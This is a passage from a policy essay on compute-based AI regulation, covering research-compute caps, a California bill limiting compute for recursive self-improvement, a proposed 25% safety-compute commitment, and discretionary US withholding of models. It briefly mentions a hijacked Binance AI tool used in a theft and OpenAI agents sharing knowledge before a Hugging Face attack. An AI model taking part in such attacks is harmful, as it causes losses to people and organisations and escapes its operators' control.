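A company that uses different kinds of chips also has to convert them into a common unit, and the ratio depends on what is measured. An H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100 by 16-bit arithmetic but 1.2 by memory bandwidth. A company that served customers on chips like the H20 could convert by memory bandwidth, which would enlarge the total and make its research look like a smaller share. Dean and Larsen would therefore make companies publish their conversion ratios.

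Capping the share of computing used for research doesn't limit the amount of research if the total grows, even if companies report the share honestly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company whose total grew at that rate could increase its research from 2 million chip-hours to 5 million within a year and remain at 20%. Better algorithms would also make each hour more productive, so regulators would probably have to keep lowering the cap to hold the pace of progress steady.

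### California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act

Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill with a cap of this kind in the California legislature on 7 December 2026, the first day of the session. His office had announced it on 4 December in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor.

A California bill would require leading developers to report each month how much computing they devote to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill would also cap the share of computing that a company can devote to recursive self-improvement, and make it wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review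 both limits every quarter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the newly introduced legislative package as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which would be much stricter than a cap unless the cap were near zero.

The effect of the cap depends on how recursive self-improvement is defined. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes it as a model designing its own successor without human input. If the law used that definition, a company could report 0% as long as an engineer approved each design. Focal News describes the bill's target as AI systems that build more capable successors. At companies where AI already writes most of the code, a broad reading of this would include nearly all research on new models, and the cap would work much like the one Dean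 and Larsen propose.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories "moving fastest" but did not name them. Identifying them could be harder than checking how much computing they use. Comparing speed requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, and no capability index has been shown to have one. The sixth-fastest company would be exempt, however close it was to the fifth. A company that slowed down because of the law might also fall out of the top five, which would free it to speed up again. The legislature could avoid this by choosing companies by their research spending or total computing.

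Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation after taking office in January. The cost of the independent evaluations is still undecided.

### A quarter of computing at 205 points

In a November 2026 forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposed a more modest commitment. Companies would use a quarter of their computing for safety by the time a model scores 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the share would rise as models became more capable. The record in November was 174, which Claude Fable 5.2 had just set.

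The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often makes up 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 comes from comparing Chernobyl with the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd calls "arguably" the most harmful AI attack so far. ptd estimates that Chernobyl caused $700 billion in damage and the theft $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the theft scored 169. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because a doubling of METR's time horizon used to correspond to about 5 points.

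These assumptions give a threshold of 205 if the Binance damage is $4.5 billion, the middle of its range. Chernobyl was then about 156 times as costly, which is 7.3 doublings. At 5 points each, that adds 36 points to 169. The damage estimate has little effect, since $3 billion gives 208 and $6 billion gives 203. The assumed doubling interval has a much larger effect. The threshold would be 191 if danger doubled every 3 points and 220 if it doubled every 7.

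ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and it is the weakest step. A task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous to automate. The Binance comparison is also doubtful. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) quotes a security executive, Ori Segal, who argued that the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft therefore says little about how much damage a model at 169 points can do.

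The score is also not stable enough for a legal threshold. Epoch AI now calculates it with a Bayesian model, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) soon objected that the results depend on how Epoch AI treats perfect scores. In the index's original formula, for example, a score of 100% would imply infinite capability, so someone has to replace it with a slightly lower number. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, replacing it with 99% places a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% places it 69 points above. Results on other benchmarks would reduce that 23-point difference, but even a small shift matters when one point decides whether a company owes a quarter of its computing.

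ptd's case for the proposal is mostly political. Other plans would limit research to less than 20% of computing, and ptd calls a 25% safety share a "bad joke" beside them, but thinks companies might actually accept it and that it would set a precedent. The date matters for that argument. If the index still gained 5 points with each doubling of the time horizon, and the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach 205 around September 2028. ptd cites an estimate that AI will outperform top experts at almost everything at about 210, so companies would have little time to use the extra safety research. They would also have a reason to relabel projects in the other direction. Moving the security project in the earlier example into the safety category would raise the company's safety share by four percentage points.

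### Governing without a published number

The US government has restricted models without naming any threshold. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before OpenAI published its proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then let them return on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts these events and adds that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's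 request.

Representative Lieu's office attributes the action against Anthropic to the models' advanced hacking ability. But no published rule set a limit on hacking ability or specified what a developer could do to make such a model acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria" (ARI (2026)). In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

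This approach has advantages in an emergency. Officials could act on an ability that had no measure in any statute, without knowing how many computing operations had produced it. A developer can't design a model to score just below an unpublished threshold. The government can also add new concerns quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that within days of the order, Senator Jim Banks asked agencies to consider AI self-improvement in their voluntary tests, which they could do without waiting for Congress.

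Discretion makes decisions unpredictable, which harms others besides the company whose model the government stops. A competitor can't learn from the decision which safeguards would have been enough, so it may spend money on the wrong ones or delay a harmless release. Outsiders can't count the harmless models that officials blocked or the dangerous ones they let through. Officials can also favour one company over another, which Porter thought fixed rules helped to prevent. Discretion seems reasonable for a restriction that lasts a few weeks if officials then publish their reasons, but it is a poor basis for deciding every major release.

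Some proposals try to keep the flexibility while allowing someone to challenge the decision. In September, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Courts could establish what "reasonable" means, though companies might wait years to find out. Another proposal, in Lawfare, would have an industry body write binding rules, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. It would apply to all frontier developers, so someone would still have to define that term, quite possibly with a number.

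### What these units leave out

Every unit described here misses some harms because it measures something else. The table gives four examples and shows whether each trigger would probably apply:

| Example | Training compute | Research spending | Number of users | General capability score | Share of computing for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University's small model for designing proteins | No | No | No | No | No |
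| Old chatbot giving bad medical advice to 100 million people | No | Only if the company is large | Yes | No | No |
| 700 agents running one mid-sized model | No | Only if the company is large | No | Only if evaluators test groups | No |
| Hiring software that marks down women | No | No | Only if many employers buy it | No | No |

The most serious gap may be in coverage of the protein model, because its possible harms include some that frontier laws are meant to prevent. President Biden's order set a lower compute threshold for biological models, but California and New York didn't copy it. A specialised test could detect a dangerous ability in such a model, but an index dominated by programming and mathematics would miss it. The Commission can consider biological inputs and outputs under Annex XIII, but only if the model is general-purpose.

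Groups of agents can be more dangerous than a test of one agent suggests. If a single agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a system and 700 try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. The real chance could be much lower, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. But agents can also share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack. Testing one agent at a time doesn't show how often copies make the same mistakes or how much sharing helps them.

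Where a model is used matters as much as the number of copies. The same model can summarise meetings at one company and control chemical equipment at another, but its scores are the same in both settings.

Supporters of frontier laws reply that other laws deal with many of these harms. An employer that discriminates breaks employment law whether a manager or a program made the decision. The EU AI Act has separate rules for hiring software that apply regardless of training compute, and European data protection law covers personal information. Bommasani and colleagues left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres because they were writing about frontier models. A rule against catastrophic accidents need not also settle wages, and a single threshold for every harm of AI would suit none of them well.

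The reply is only as strong as those other laws. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have made employers tell workers when AI was involved in decisions about them and would have required human review. Newsom vetoed it for its "overly broad restrictions", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Workers there can still sue over discrimination, but an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them has little chance of proving it. The reply is weaker still for the protein model and the 700 agents, since employment and privacy laws cover neither.
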